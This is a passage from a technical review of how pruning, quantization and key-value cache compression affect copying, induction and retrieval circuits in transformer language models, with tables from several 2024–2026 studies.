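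Pruning can also impair a model's use of information in the prompt. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, tested pruned models on commands for household devices. The models lost details that depend on the particular home before they lost the general intent of a command, even though they had been trained further after pruning.

Pruning heads can improve perplexity while reducing how often a model reproduces its training text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2-XL, choosing them to preserve performance on Wikipedia text. Perplexity on such text improved from 10.1 to 9.2, and the number of training passages that the model continued word for word, given the first 32 tokens, fell from 5,540 to 473. Removing 729 random heads reduced that number to 330 but raised perplexity to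 147. The perplexity improvement may be specific to Wikipedia, since the choice of heads favored that kind of text.

### Twelve pruned versions of GPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied how pruning affects a known circuit, the one GPT-2 small uses for the IOI task, in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, choosing them at random or in order of magnitude, smallest first. A head's magnitude was the norm (overall size) of its query weights, and a neuron's was the norm of its input weights. They did not retrain the 12 resulting models.

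The table combines their results on 300 IOI sentences, on the greater-than task and on children's stories.

| Removed | IOI accuracy | IOI logit difference | Greater-than accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 94.0% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 51.4% | 0.20 | 66.1% | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 49.9% | 140 |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 17.7% | −2.48 | 0.2% | 74.6 |
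| 30% of neurons, at random | 35.6% | −0.90 | 33.8% | 102 |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | 45.7% | −0.20 | 53.5% | 41.2 |
| 50% of heads, at random | 31.0% | −0.59 | 1.0% | 141 |
| 50% of neurons, by magnitude | 33.7% | −1.32 | 0.0% | 262 |
| 50% of neurons, at random | 38.2% | −0.50 | 0.0% | 300 |
| 70% of heads, by magnitude | 47.9% | −0.11 | 17.7% | 83.8 |
| 70% of heads, at random | 41.6% | −0.24 | 8.2% | 538 |
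| 70% of neurons, by magnitude | 42.2% | −0.69 | 0.0% | 18,934 |
| 70% of neurons, at random | 47.9% | −0.04 | 0.0% | 1,126 |

Removing half the heads by magnitude deleted the end of the circuit. The name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers no longer contributed anything, and accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Even removing 30% of the heads deleted 10 of the 26 circuit heads and left the name movers with only 9% of their direct contribution. Query weights don't affect what a head writes, so a head can have a low score and still be essential to the output.

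Accuracy was below 50% and the average logit difference was slightly negative, which contradicts Faumi and Sumanathilaka's suggestion that the rest of the model still favors the right name in most sentences.

### Heads that point at the wrong name

Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, but the model chose the wrong name in more than four out of five sentences. Checking only that the circuit's heads were still there would have missed this failure. Name mover 9.6 put 65% of its attention on the two occurrences of "John" and 5% on "Mary", while name mover 9.9 put 60% on "John" and 12% on "Mary". The heads still copied the name they attended to, but their input now made them attend mostly to the wrong one, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka call inversion.

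Path patching suggests that this happened because the S-inhibition heads stopped steering the name movers away from "John". Their influence fell by 117%, so on average it slightly reversed. Removing heads at random had a similar but weaker effect, probably because it damaged earlier parts of the circuit while some name movers survived.

Direct logit attribution shows that the inverted heads account for only part of the model's preference for the wrong name. The name movers' contribution went from +3.58 to −1.10, the backups' from +0.43 to −0.51, and the negative name movers' from −2.09 to about +0.48. A positive contribution favors the right name, so this last change helped, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka count it as harmful too. The negative name movers suppress the name they attend to, which helps if that name is now "John". With the S-inhibition heads, the four groups add up to about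 −1.05, less than half of the total of −2.48, so most of the preference for the wrong name came from elsewhere in the model.

Eleven of the 12 pruned models favored the wrong name on average, as DistilGPT-2 does. Damaged models may simply prefer the more frequent or more recent name, without any reversal of the circuit.

### Small neurons or large ones?

The paper contradicts itself about which neurons were removed. The method section says that neurons with the smallest input weights were removed first. But the paper explains the inversion by saying that pruning removed "the largest MLP neurons", and later passages refer to the "highest-weight" and "highest-activating" neurons. Either the code did the opposite of what the paper describes or the explanation is wrong.

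The results don't show which. At 30%, removing neurons by magnitude hurt both tasks more than removing them at random, which would be surprising if only the weakest neurons were removed. But it raised perplexity less, as one would expect from removing weak neurons.

Another possible explanation is that the magnitude method took most of its neurons from a few layers. It ranked all neurons in the model together, while the random method removed the same share from every layer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also passed the pruned models' activations through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features and then reconstructs them. The autoencoder's reconstruction error in layer 1 was 156 after magnitude pruning, compared with 0.69 after random pruning and 0.44 in the intact model. This would fit heavy losses in an early layer. Counting the neurons removed from each layer would be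 a simple way to check.

The percentages also make neurons look more important relative to heads than they are. The MLPs of GPT-2 small contain about twice as many weights as its attention layers, so removing 30% of the neurons deletes about as many weights as removing 60% of the heads.

The claim that the usual measures miss the failure is only partly right. By perplexity, the inverted model was less damaged than the one that lost 30% of its heads at random, although it did much worse on the IOI task. But its perplexity had still risen from 11.5 to 74.6, so the probability of the right token was typically only about 15% of its former value, and no developer would consider such a model intact. Its accuracy of 17.7%, which the paper calls "only modestly reduced", is about 11 standard errors below chance on 300 sentences, so accuracy alone reveals a systematic preference for the wrong name.

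All the experiments used a single random seed. The seed matters little for magnitude pruning, which always removes the same parts, but each result for random pruning comes from one draw. The lack of retraining is a more serious limitation, since developers often train a model further after pruning it. A few updates might restore the signal that steers the name movers, or the model might learn another way to do the task. Larger models may also have more redundancy.

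### Pruning the year comparison

On the greater-than task, removing heads by magnitude gradually reduced performance, while removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude reduced accuracy to almost zero. This fits Hanna and colleagues' circuit, in which the MLPs do the comparison. The result on indirect object identification (IOI) is harder to predict from a list of circuit heads, because neurons matter in that task mainly through their effect on the heads' inputs.

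Faumi and Sumanathilaka also report how pruning affected individual heads in the greater-than circuit, but only one of the six heads they examined, 9.1, is among the seven that Hanna and colleagues identified. The choice of heads affects their account of how signals move between heads, but not their accuracy figures.

### Does pruning make circuits simpler?

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a vision transformer, which classifies images, is easier to understand when it has fewer weights. For each of 100 classes, such as the American alligator, Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes (individual activations, or whole heads for queries, keys and values) that reproduced the model's decisions about that class.

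In the original model, these circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes on average. In models pruned with Wanda to 70% or 90% sparsity and then retrained, they contained 15.6–15.9%. The pruned circuits had far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Retraining alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% sparsity added another 0.58.

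Ablating most nodes makes the model's normalization layers amplify the rest, so a few nodes can appear to have the effect of many. This could make pruned circuits look smaller than the originals, so Zhang limited the amplification and compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well.

The original circuits did show where pruning caused damage. In a model pruned to 70% without retraining, accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring the pruned weights inside the alligator circuit returned it to 92%. Across all classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in log-probability, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. This is good evidence that a circuit found before compression can identify the weights a decision depends on, though nobody has used this test to show the same for induction heads.

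### Training with sparse weights from the start

Circuits become smaller when most of a model's weights are kept at zero during training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code in this way (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the nonzero share to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

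One of these circuits closely resembles induction. It tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow it. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position where the code assigns the variable's value. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the copied name to find that position and retrieve the type. The standard induction circuit also has an earlier head that labels a position and a later head that finds it, but it repeats the token found there instead of using the retrieved information to choose between two continuations.

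*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on most tasks but found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, Drori ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and it found a circuit with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy.

In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. It was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender. The circuits were extracted using examples with names of opposite gender, and many of them almost always failed when the genders matched. These circuits probably chose the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. Drori's results cast doubt on the extraction method, but they don't show that sparse training fails to simplify a model.

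Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organized differently. Testing this would require training the same architecture with and without sparsity. For language models, the main obstacle is compute, since Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses less compute by rewriting the weights of a trained model as products of sparse matrices. According to Zhang, this also yields smaller circuits at equal fidelity, but it creates new units instead of keeping the original heads and neurons.

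## Copying and retrieval under four-bit quantization

Quantization keeps every head and neuron, so an induction circuit can't lose parts as it can in distillation or pruning. Developers can round the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a text) or both. Weights stay fixed after training, so developers can analyze them in advance and correct some of the rounding errors. Activations differ for every text, so the model must round them as it runs.

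### Steps, the deadzone and rotation

A common four-bit scheme for activations has 15 evenly spaced levels, from −7 to 7 steps. The largest activation at each token position determines the size of the step:

$$s = \frac{\alpha \max_j |h_j|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits, and the clipping ratio $\alpha$ is at most 1. The model replaces each activation $h_j$ with the nearest level. A smaller $\alpha$ gives finer steps but cuts off the largest values.

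Suppose four activations are 0.7, 0.44, 0.44 and −0.44, and $\alpha$ is 1. The step is 0.1, and the activations round to 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4. If the first activation is 7 instead, the step grows to 1. The other three are now less than half a step from zero, so they all round to zero. The range of values that round to zero is called the deadzone.

Rotating the activations before rounding can prevent this. The rotation multiplies them by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign:

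$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Stage | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Rounded without rotation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 2.84 |
| Rotated, then rounded | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 2.66 |
| Rotated back | 6.91 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

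Every value is now off by 0.09, but the small ones are still there. With only four activations, the rotation roughly halves the largest one. Across 9,728 activations, it would divide a single large value by about 99.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured the deadzone (the range of values that round to zero) in real models. The worst case was the input to the last weight matrix of each MLP. Without rotation, four-bit quantization rounded 93–98% of its values to zero, removing 19–31% of its energy (the sum of the squared values). Rotating the input across its full width reduced these figures to 19–22% of the values and 0.5% of the energy.

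### Rounding the activations at one layer

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested copying with three tasks made of random tokens. In the induction task, the model must repeat the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The distant copying task is the same but covers a longer span. In the retrieval task, the prompt lists key-value pairs, and the model must give the value for one of the keys. All three tasks measure accuracy, so they show whether the model can still copy but not which heads do it.

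The first experiment rounded only the residual stream, one layer at a time, at three different depths. All the tasks were run on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, and a smaller set of measurements was made on eight more models. For comparison, the rounding error was replaced with random noise of the same size, or each error kept its size but was given a random sign. The table shows the median percentage of the intact model's accuracy that remained.

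| Change to the activations | Induction | Distant copying | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to four bits | 68.1 | 66.2 | 27.2 |
| Rounded to three bits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random noise, same size as three-bit error | 68.1 | 69.8 | 21.9 |
| Three-bit error with random signs | 69.5 | 67.7 | 18.8 |
| Rotated, then rounded to three bits | 98.0 | 98.1 | 69.4 |

At three bits, real rounding error eliminated induction, while noise of the same size left two thirds of it. The signs of the errors matter so much because of the deadzone, the range of values that round to zero. Rounding sets every value in this range to zero, so a value of 0.44 gets an error of −0.44. If the signs were random, half of such values would become zero and the other half would double, so the signal would survive on average.

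Perplexity differed in the same way. Across all 12 models, median perplexity after three-bit rounding was 37 times the perplexity after matching noise. At six and eight bits, the two were equal.

The models varied widely around the four-bit median, with GPT-2 small keeping 93% of its induction accuracy and Pythia-1.4B only 1%. Rotation helped all four models at three bits, but it made the errors smaller as well as removing their pattern, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from removing the pattern.

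### Rounding every layer

In practice, developers who quantize activations do so throughout the model, usually after a rotation. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the input to every weight matrix in this way, choosing the clipping ratio that gave the lowest perplexity. In a separate test, they rounded the weights with GPTQ, which adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for errors from those already rounded. The retrieval prompts contained 16 pairs. TriviaQA consists of factual questions, given here without a passage that contains the answer. Accuracy is in percent.

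| Model | Four-bit parts | Perplexity | Induction | Retrieval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.81 | 97.1 | 49.5 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weights | 8.11 | 96.7 | 47.2 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Activations | 8.36 | 96.1 | 44.3 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Both | 8.74 | 95.5 | 38.2 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 7.90 | 97.8 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Weights | 8.08 | 97.8 | 48.1 | not reported |
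| Qwen3-4B | Activations | 8.68 | 97.5 | 50.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 8.90 | 97.3 | 46.5 | 38.5 |

Four-bit quantization barely reduces accuracy on induction, although the task is so easy for these models that small losses are hard to see. Llama's error rate still rose by about half, from 2.9% to 4.5%. Accuracy fell much more on retrieval and factual recall. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, as quantization raised its retrieval accuracy from 44.2% to 49.3%. Sathyanarayanan and Xu cannot explain this increase.

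Perplexity was a good guide to which of two settings for the same model lost more factual knowledge. The setting with the larger rise in perplexity lost more in 33 of 34 comparisons. The researchers argue that perplexity still understates the damage, since a rise of 6–16% came with a 10–17% drop in TriviaQA accuracy in three models. But percentage changes in perplexity and accuracy are on different scales, so neither is the "true" size of the damage.

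Comparisons at similar perplexity are more convincing. With a clipping ratio of 1, four-bit activations gave Llama-3.2-3B a perplexity of 8.84 and lowered its TriviaQA score by 11.6 percentage points. Matched random noise gave a perplexity of 8.94 but lowered the score by 36.1 points. The models were also more likely to lose obscure facts. With the best four-bit activation setting, each of the four models lost 43–51% of the answers that only it had gotten right. Three of them lost 6–9% of the answers that all four had gotten right, while Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%.

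In five rotated models, noise matched to the real rounding error did 81–121% as much damage to induction as the error itself. Without rotation, it did only about half as much in the two models tested at six bits. At four bits without rotation, both models broke down, and the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B rose to 35,162.

Rotation can also be incomplete. QuaRot, a widely used method, can't construct a single Hadamard matrix for one of Qwen3-4B's layer widths, 9,728. The obvious workaround is to rotate 19 blocks of 512 values separately, but a large value then spreads only within its block. Sathyanarayanan and Xu used an older construction to build a matrix for the full width. This reduced the average loss on TriviaQA from 11.2 to 6.0 points but made no clear difference on random-token retrieval.

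Retrieval can get worse while accuracy on factual questions improves. Training most of Qwen3-4B's rotations to reduce the language-modeling loss lowered perplexity from 10.29 to 9.73 and raised TriviaQA accuracy by 2.6 points, but retrieval fell by 6.2 points. Random-token retrieval is useful for studying a circuit, but it can't replace a test on ordinary text.

### Few heads for induction, dozens for retrieval

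To find out where the damage passes through the model, Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran three models with rotated four-bit activations and full-precision weights, then restored the full-precision output of selected heads. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the right token, the share of the damage that this repairs is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{4-bit}}}{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{4-bit}}}.$$

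They ranked the heads with a gradient-based estimate on 500 prompts and measured the actual effects on another 500. For the top 12 heads in each task, they also used path patching to restore the signal from one head to another.

| Result | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 1,152 | 672 | 448 |
| Retrieval damage repaired by restoring the top 30 heads | 71% | 74% | 59% |
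| Retrieval: heads out of 12 that help when restored alone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction: heads out of 12 that help when restored alone | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Retrieval: connections between heads that help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction: connections between heads that help | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Induction therefore depends on a few heads that matter individually, while the damage to retrieval is spread over dozens. Each retrieval head may still be important, because restoring just one won't help if a later step needs several.

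In Qwen3-4B, a head in layer 2 seems to feed the queries and keys of heads in layers 22–24, which then write to the output, much as in the standard induction circuit. Sathyanarayanan and Xu call these connections only suggestive, because they tested about 120 per model and about three would test positive by chance. An attention plot of the layer 2 head would help show whether it is a previous-token head. The damage under study was also small, since Qwen3-4B's induction accuracy had fallen only from 97.8% to 97.2%.

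Restoring only the attention patterns of Qwen3-4B's top 30 heads repaired 27% of the damage from quantization to induction, while restoring only their value vectors repaired 44%, so the heads mostly still attended to the right place but read less accurate information there. For retrieval, the patterns repaired 47% and the values 24%, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure which repaired more.

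### Why protecting the retrieval heads failed

Keeping activations at eight bits in the 30 heads that appear to account for most of the damage improved retrieval only modestly. In Qwen3-4B, this required eight-bit activations for only 1% of the multiplications. With a clipping ratio of 1, it raised retrieval accuracy from 42.6% to 44.4%, compared with 51.0% for the intact model. Llama-3.2-3B gained 2.4 points and Qwen3-1.7B gained 4.0. With the better clipping ratios developers would normally choose, the gains were 0.3 to 1.7 points. Protecting the heads made no clear difference to accuracy on factual questions or questions about long documents.

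This is compatible with the 71% from the patching experiment. Patching gives a head the output it would have had in an undamaged model, where all earlier layers are also accurate. Eight-bit precision protects only the head's own calculations, so its input still contains errors from earlier layers. Much of the damage therefore passes through the heads, but it may arise elsewhere.

Strengthening the heads did not repair the damage either. Doubling the output of the 30 heads that attended most to the answer raised four-bit Qwen3-4B from 42.0% to 54.1% on another set of prompts. But it also raised the full-precision model from 51.9% to 60.9%, so the gap between them only narrowed from 9.9 to 6.8 percentage points.

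Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether the failures occur because rounding errors make a head attend to the wrong key. They compared the size of the errors in the attention scores with the gap between the scores of the right key and the highest-scoring wrong key. This calculation predicted failure in 1% of cases, but the model failed in 37%. They considered each head separately, so the calculation would not capture failures that arise from many small errors together.

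### Rounding only the weights

Errors in the weights of early layers could grow as they pass through later ones. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, found that these errors grow rapidly in models with random weights but much more slowly in trained models, even though training included no rounding.

Quantizing to four or eight bits usually has mild effects. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that accuracy on tasks such as reading comprehension and sentiment classification mostly fell by 1–4%, with exceptions such as a 14% drop for four-bit Llama-2-7B on detecting toxic comments. Quantization hardly changed the share of neurons that were never active or, in most cases, how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. The paper's four-bit method rounds only weights, while its eight-bit method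 also rounds most activations during multiplication.

Stable neuron counts don't show that the neurons still represent the same things. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) reports a case in which rounding the weights to six bits slightly improved perplexity, but only 51.3% of the active features survived.

Induction also tolerates weight rounding well. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests of Qwen3-8B, the full-precision model scored 97.3% on induction and 48.0% on retrieval. With four-bit weights, the scores barely changed under GPTQ, at 97.2% and 47.7%. Under AWQ, which protects the weights that multiply large activations, induction stayed at 97.0% but retrieval fell to 38.3%. Rounding the activations to four bits as well, without rotation, reduced induction to 84.0% with AWQ and 14.7% with GPTQ. Rounding only the weights, even to three bits, did less damage,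 leaving induction at 96.6% with GPTQ.

### Degradation at four bits, collapse at two

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that weight quantization can fail in two ways. In signal degradation, the model still computes as usual but less precisely. In computation collapse, its components stop working. They found signal degradation at four and three bits and computation collapse at two, mainly with GPTQ and, in a separate check, with AWQ. They don't consider these bit widths fixed boundaries. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

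| Weights | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.4 | 56.8 |
| Four bits | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Three bits | 49.1 | 10.2 |
| Two bits | 24.2 | 1.0 |

Random guessing yields a score of 25% on MMLU. The three-bit results show that "degradation" can leave a model nearly useless for some purposes, perhaps because small errors accumulate over the steps of a math problem.

Zhou and colleagues measured the entropy of attention, scaled so that 0 means all attention is on one token and 1 means it is spread equally over all tokens. At four bits, entropy was only slightly higher than normal. At two bits, it was high in every layer (above 0.8 in the middle and late layers with AWQ), and attention also moved to different tokens. The researchers didn't test induction heads separately, but a head that attends almost equally to every token can't pick out the one to copy.

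The repairs worked only for the milder failure. Zhou and colleagues tested them on factual questions that each model answered correctly at full precision but got wrong at four bits. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, keeping the first two layers at eight bits recovered about 67% of these answers. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, where the damage was spread more evenly, protecting the most vulnerable weights recovered 40% and 34%. Amplifying the prediction from the layer with the most confident output increased recovery to between 64% and 81% across the four models.

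These percentages overstate the benefit of repair, because the four-bit models score zero on the selected questions by definition. Switching Llama from GPTQ to AWQ recovered 28% of the answers without any repair. The percentages also leave out any previously correct answers that a repair might make wrong.

Neither protecting sensitive parts nor adding a correction to the weights restored the model at two bits. Rounding only Llama's first two layers to two bits, with the other 30 at full precision, reduced accuracy from 100% to 42% on questions that the four-bit model answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such a model needs retraining.

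They also found that the two-bit errors point in much the same directions as the original activations, and infer that the errors directly damage the signal. This inference may be partly circular, because the error is defined as the new activations minus the original ones. If the two are unrelated, the error will still contain the original activations with their sign reversed.

### How much of the damage reaches the answer

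Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how the rest of a model compensates for damaged heads. In six Pythia models, they quantized only the heads that find names in the IOI task, rounding their weights to four bits. They then compared the fall in these heads' direct contribution to the logit difference with the fall in the logit difference itself.

In Pythia-410M, deliberately crude rounding of ten heads reduced their contribution to the logit difference by 1.70, but the total difference fell by only 0.54. Part of the compensation came from suppression heads, similar to head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, because they had less to suppress.

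With more careful rounding, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in Pythia-410M and 91% in the 12-billion-parameter model, with some variation at the sizes in between, so small models are a poor guide to how well large ones will tolerate such damage. But Gupta and colleagues left all other weights at full precision, including those of the suppressing heads. Rounding the whole model may also damage the heads that compensate.

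Gupta and colleagues compared similar amounts of damage, so their result doesn't show that rounding always harms large models more. Rounding can do less damage to a large model. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations at one layer to three bits, Qwen2.5-32B kept 98% of its induction accuracy, while three of the four smaller models lost nearly all of theirs and GPT-2 small kept only 4%.

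## Compression designed to keep the copying heads

Developers usually compress a model without checking which of its heads copy or retrieve. Some newer methods find these heads first, then compress the rest of the model more heavily. Most of these methods aim to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts.

### The key-value cache

A model generates text one token at a time. At each step, every head needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These stay the same, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them. Every new token adds entries, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

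Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values, which makes 128 sets. Each key or value consists of 64 numbers of two bytes, so the cache grows by

$$128 \times 2 \times 64 \times 2 = 32{,}768 \text{ bytes per token}.$$

The cache for a text of 4,096 tokens takes up 134 megabytes. At 100,000 tokens, it reaches 3.3 gigabytes, more than the model's weights.

### RazorAttention

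Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RazorAttention*, shortened the cache without retraining the model. They observed that most heads attend mainly to nearby tokens or to the first few tokens of the text, so these heads have little use for the keys and values in between. For most models, the method has five steps:

1. Draw a sequence of random tokens (2,500, for example) and repeat it four times.
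2. Give each head an induction score, which works like the prefix-matching score, and an echo score, which is its attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token itself.
3. Keep the full cache for the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores.
4. In all other heads, keep only the first four tokens and the most recent fifth of the text, or the most recent 4,000 tokens if that is more.
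5. Replace the dropped tokens in those heads with a single "compensation token", whose key $\hat{k}$ and value $\hat{v}$ are the averages of theirs.

If a head has dropped $N_d$ tokens and $R$ is the set of tokens it still has, its output for a query $q$ is

$$\frac{N_d\, e^{q \cdot \hat{k}}\, \hat{v} + \sum_{n \in R} e^{q \cdot k_n} v_n}{N_d\, e^{q \cdot \hat{k}} + \sum_{n \in R} e^{q \cdot k_n}}.$$

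The factor $N_d$ gives the compensation token as much weight as $N_d$ separate tokens with the same key. The head can still use the general content of the dropped text but can no longer pick out individual words from it.

Echo heads behave like the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit. Previous-token heads need no protection, because the shortened cache always includes the token they attend to.

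For texts of at least 20,000 tokens, the cache shrinks to $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ of its normal size, a 3.1-fold reduction. At 8,000 tokens, the same settings leave 57.5% of the cache, and below 4,000 they save nothing. The savings are also smaller in models whose heads share keys and values, because a whole group keeps its full cache if any of its heads qualifies.

The table shows average scores on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts. StreamingLLM keeps only the first and most recent tokens in every head. H2O drops the tokens that have received the least attention so far.

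| Model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | RazorAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 36.0 | 17.0 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 46.2 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.4 | 9.9 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 36.4 | 16.3 | 35.7 | 36.5 |

The Baichuan model's attention formula penalizes distance, so Tang and colleagues calculated each head's range from its weights instead of using induction scores. The Baichuan results therefore provide no evidence about induction scores.

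RazorAttention beats H2O by only 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, but the difference can matter more when a question concerns a minor detail. In one example, Tang and colleagues inserted Mary's and Bob's favorite numbers into a document about military construction budgets. The model gave both numbers with RazorAttention and neither with H2O. With SnapKV, which selects tokens by their relevance to the first question, it gave Mary's number but not Bob's.

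### Taking the distant text away from induction heads

Tang and colleagues varied the share of protected induction heads in Qwen1.5-7B and tested whether the model could find a sentence hidden in a long text. With 5% of heads protected as induction heads and 1% as echo heads, it scored 69.5%. The score rose to 78.4% with 8% protected as induction heads, 84.6% with 11% and 86.6% with 14%, compared with 87.1% for the full cache. In Llama-2-7B, also protecting 1% of heads as echo heads clearly improved retrieval. Tang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads, which would fit Xu's finding that duplicate-token heads contribute to induction in OLMoE.

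In the conference version of *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared protecting the selected heads with protecting a random 15% of heads and protecting none. When none are protected, every induction head loses access to the distant text. The table shows scores on three question-answering tasks.

| Heads with a full cache | MultiFieldQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.9 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
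| Selected 15% | 46.7 | 50.5 | 36.1 |
| Random 15% | 38.3 | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| None | 37.4 | 42.4 | 31.3 |

Protecting random heads is hardly better than protecting none, so the choice of heads clearly matters. But the gap between selected and random heads may be slightly inflated. The scores for the selected heads almost match those of the complete method in the 2024 version, so they may include the benefit of the compensation token. An earlier test on MultiFieldQA without that token scored 45.5 with the selected heads protected and 40.7 with random ones.

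### A stricter comparison

*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) compared RazorAttention's ranking of heads with other ways of choosing which heads to restrict. The restricted heads could attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, a much shorter window than RazorAttention's 4,000 or more. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores, in percent, for finding hidden sentences, on which the unrestricted model scored 99.1%.

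| Selection method | 25% restricted | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers at regular intervals | 72.9 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| RazorAttention's ranking | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| Fisher (estimated effect on the loss) | 94.2 | 89.3 | 63.4 | 29.0 |
| BOSCH | 98.9 | 90.3 | 72.7 | 42.5 |

RazorAttention's ranking was among the best of the older methods, but BOSCH did better in all four Qwen3 models at every level of restriction. With 25% of heads restricted, Qwen3-8B scored 41.2 on LongBench using RazorAttention's ranking and 52.2 using BOSCH. The unrestricted model scored 57.1.

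At 87.5%, RazorAttention's ranking leaves about as many heads unrestricted as the original method does, but the model loses most of its retrieval ability. The shorter window is a likely reason, because heads that seem local on random tokens may still need text from a few thousand tokens back.

BOSCH measures how sensitive each layer is, gives each layer a quota of heads to restrict, and then searches for combinations of heads that work well together. Ghaddar and colleagues argue that this search is necessary, rather than a single ranking of heads, because restricting some heads changes what the others do. Of the heads that BOSCH restricted at the 25% level, 26–30% were unrestricted at the 50% level. This fits their argument, but a search among many nearly equal combinations could also produce such turnover by chance.

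### Gather and aggregate heads

Retrieval often requires more than finding a repeated token. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a pair of heads that retrieves information from whole segments of text. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head collects the content of each answer option at the line break that ends it. An aggregate head in a later layer attends from the end of the prompt to the line break of the correct option and retrieves its letter. As in the induction circuit, the first head stores information that the second head uses to find the right position.

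Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two. This model still scored 66% on MMLU, which requires answering with a letter. Without the gather head it scored 24%, and without the aggregate head 26%, about the same as guessing. Its average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense, which don't require picking a letter, stayed at 39%.

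In the complete model, other heads can partly compensate for a removed head. Its accuracy at looking up a value in a list of 20 key-value pairs fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Disabling the 20 most important retrieval heads lowered the MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, but lowered the average on the six other tests only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

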